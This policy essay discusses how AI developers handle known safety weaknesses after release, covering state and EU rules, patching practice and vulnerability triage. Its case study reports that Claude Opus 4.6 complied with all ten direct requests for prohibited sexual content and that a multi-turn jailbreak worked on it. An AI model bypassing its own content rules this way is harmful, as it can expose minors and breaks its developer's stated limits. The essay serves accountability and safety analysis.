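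The law does not set the threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. A developer can lawfully leave a weakness in place if its framework allows this and the developer describes the risk truthfully. The law also defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Most fraud, data theft and sexual image abuse causes far less harm than that.

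California's law is stricter than the developers' marginal-risk arguments on one point. It excludes information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI foundation model, such as a textbook. A company therefore can't use this exclusion just because a competitor's chatbot provides the same information.

Scott notes in *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?* that New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments replaced the ban with duties modelled on California's. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and California usually gives them 15 days, but neither state sets a deadline for fixing the weakness behind the incident.

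Laws that punish companies for breaking promises may also encourage them to make vague ones. Scott reports that a lawyer warned TechCrunch that an overly specific promise can become a deceptive marketing claim if the company fails to keep it. A court can test "fewer than one in 20" more easily than "sufficiently minimise". The European approach partly avoids this problem by requiring measurable criteria. Anthropic keeps its legal commitments in separate compliance documents, so it can change its voluntary policy without necessarily changing what it has promised a regulator.

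The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Until those standards exist, the companies have considerable freedom to decide what auditors check, and an auditor could confirm that a company followed its own rules even if those rules allowed a serious weakness.

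### An old model with a known weakness

Developers usually put their best safeguards into their newest models, but customers can keep using older ones for months or years. In August 2026 TechCrunch directly asked Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, for sexually explicit content. Anthropic's rules prohibit such content, but the model complied in all ten attempts, according to Begeek's *Claude : des garde-fous sexuels faciles à contourner* (2026).

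The model complied with all ten requests, which is a small sample but strong evidence that it usually complies. If its true compliance rate were below 74%, ten out of ten would happen less than 5% of the time. A British researcher had also found a jailbreak that worked on Opus 4.6 over several messages. Newer models, from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5, resisted it, so Anthropic had evidently improved this safeguard in its later models while still selling Opus 4.6.

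Opus 4.6 was still popular. On one day in August, it received about 1.17 million requests through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models. That count excludes requests sent to it directly or through a cloud provider. Opus 3 and Haiku 4.5 had the same weakness and were also still available. Haiku 4.5 received five million requests through OpenRouter on its busiest day that month.

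The researcher reported the problem through Anthropic's bug bounty and by email to its user safety team, but received only automated replies. The bounty programme focuses on universal jailbreaks, so a report about erotic text may have been outside its scope. But the researcher cannot tell from an automated reply whether the company considered the weakness and accepted it or never looked at the report.

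Anthropic argues in its defence that prohibited content ranges from benign to harmful, and that it sometimes monitors the less serious kinds without blocking them. It says sexual and romantic uses make up less than 0.1% of conversations, and that a weakness in this area doesn't prove its cyber or biology safeguards are weak too. The last point is right, because separate filters cover the most dangerous subjects. Explicit fiction written for an adult who asked for it also does far less harm than a working cyberattack.

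The defence is weaker for children. Anthropic requires users to be at least 18, but in a 2025 Pew survey 3% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had used Claude. Colorado recently passed a law requiring operators of conversational AI to estimate users' ages and to prevent sexually explicit content when they know a user is a minor. Begeek suggests that an easy jailbreak could make it harder for a company to argue that it had taken all technically feasible measures. That would be harder still to argue if newer models resisted the jailbreak.

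The risk from an old model also varies by subject. Opus 4.6 is much worse than Fable 5.2 at finding new software flaws, so an attacker who chooses it for its weaker safeguards gives up some ability. But Opus 4.6 is fully capable of writing explicit text. When a harm requires little capability, the developer's protection against it is only as strong as the weakest safeguard on any model it still sells.

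Dubach (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reported in November that Anthropic still offered the model and listed 5 February 2027 as its earliest retirement date. If Anthropic keeps to that date, the weakness will have remained available for more than five months after TechCrunch's test. Scott points out that customers who build on an older version also inherit weaknesses that the developer has fixed in newer ones.

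Anthropic could retrain the old model, add a filter or withdraw the model sooner. Retraining might change how it behaves in products that customers have already tested, and early withdrawal would force customers to switch models. A filter for explicit content would be less disruptive, though it would sometimes block medical questions and ordinary fiction. Anthropic could also apply the filter only to products that are likely to have young users.

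### Repair after release

In 2024, before it had deployed its first biology classifiers, Anthropic described how it planned to repair jailbreaks. When monitoring or a bug bounty revealed a new jailbreak, the company would retrain its filters to block it and test the result. If it could not do so immediately, it would strengthen the model's instructions in the meantime. Anthropic called these plans non-binding. Its current policy keeps the bug bounties and threat intelligence but sets no deadline for repairs.

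The duty to report on new models has gaps too. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos*, an online post, argues that the company broke its own policy in the spring. That policy required Anthropic to publish a risk discussion when it released a significantly more capable model, and the post presents evidence that selected partners had Mythos Preview well before the company published anything on 7 April. Anthropic revised its rules for such updates in May. For chemical and biological risks, the current version requires an analysis when Anthropic deploys a model "publicly", which appears to let it share a model first with selected customers, who often have the fewest filters.

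Incident reporting laws cover some of what happens after release. Under the EU's Code, a company must make a first report of a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. But a jailbreak that nobody has yet used to cause harm may not count as an incident, so a company that discovers one can often decide alone whether to fix it, monitor it or leave it.

### How software companies leave flaws unfixed

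Security teams have made decisions like this for decades. They know of far more software flaws than they can repair, so they rank them and fix the most urgent first. FIRST, the organisation behind the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates that attackers only ever exploit 2 to 7% of published flaws. A team that repaired flaws in random order would spend most of its time on ones nobody was going to exploit.

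The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a public list of flaws that attackers have already exploited, and federal agencies must fix each one by a set date. This means that whoever would have to pay for the most urgent repairs doesn't get to decide whether to make them. AI developers face no equivalent rule. A comparable one might give a developer a week to block a jailbreak that criminals are using, however severe the developer has rated it.

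A jailbreak that only unlocks harmless requests the filter blocks as a safety margin clearly belongs at the bottom of such a ranking, as does one that makes an old model write explicit stories for adults. Blocking these jailbreaks may harm honest users more than it protects anyone. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons belongs at the top even if nobody has used it, because the first use could be catastrophic.

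A software patch usually fixes one flaw without changing the rest of the program, but users have to install it. An AI developer can update a filter for every customer at once, but the new filter may block more harmless requests, as Fable 5's did in June, and attackers may still get past it by rewording their requests. Leaving a minor jailbreak unfixed is therefore easier to defend than leaving a software flaw that a vendor could fix without making the product worse for its customers.

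Software companies tend to be better at recording what they leave unfixed. Well-run security teams write down each risk they accept, name the person responsible and set a date to reconsider it. Vendors also announce when they will stop repairing an old product, so customers know when to replace it. Anthropic publishes retirement dates for its models, but a customer choosing Opus 4.6 in August would have had to learn about its weakness from the press.

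A list of working jailbreaks would help attackers, so developers have good reason not to publish every detail. They could still state which prohibited uses each model on sale no longer reliably refuses, why they have left each weakness in place and when they will review that decision. Such a statement about Opus 4.6 would have told attackers almost nothing new, because anyone could discover the weakness by asking the model.
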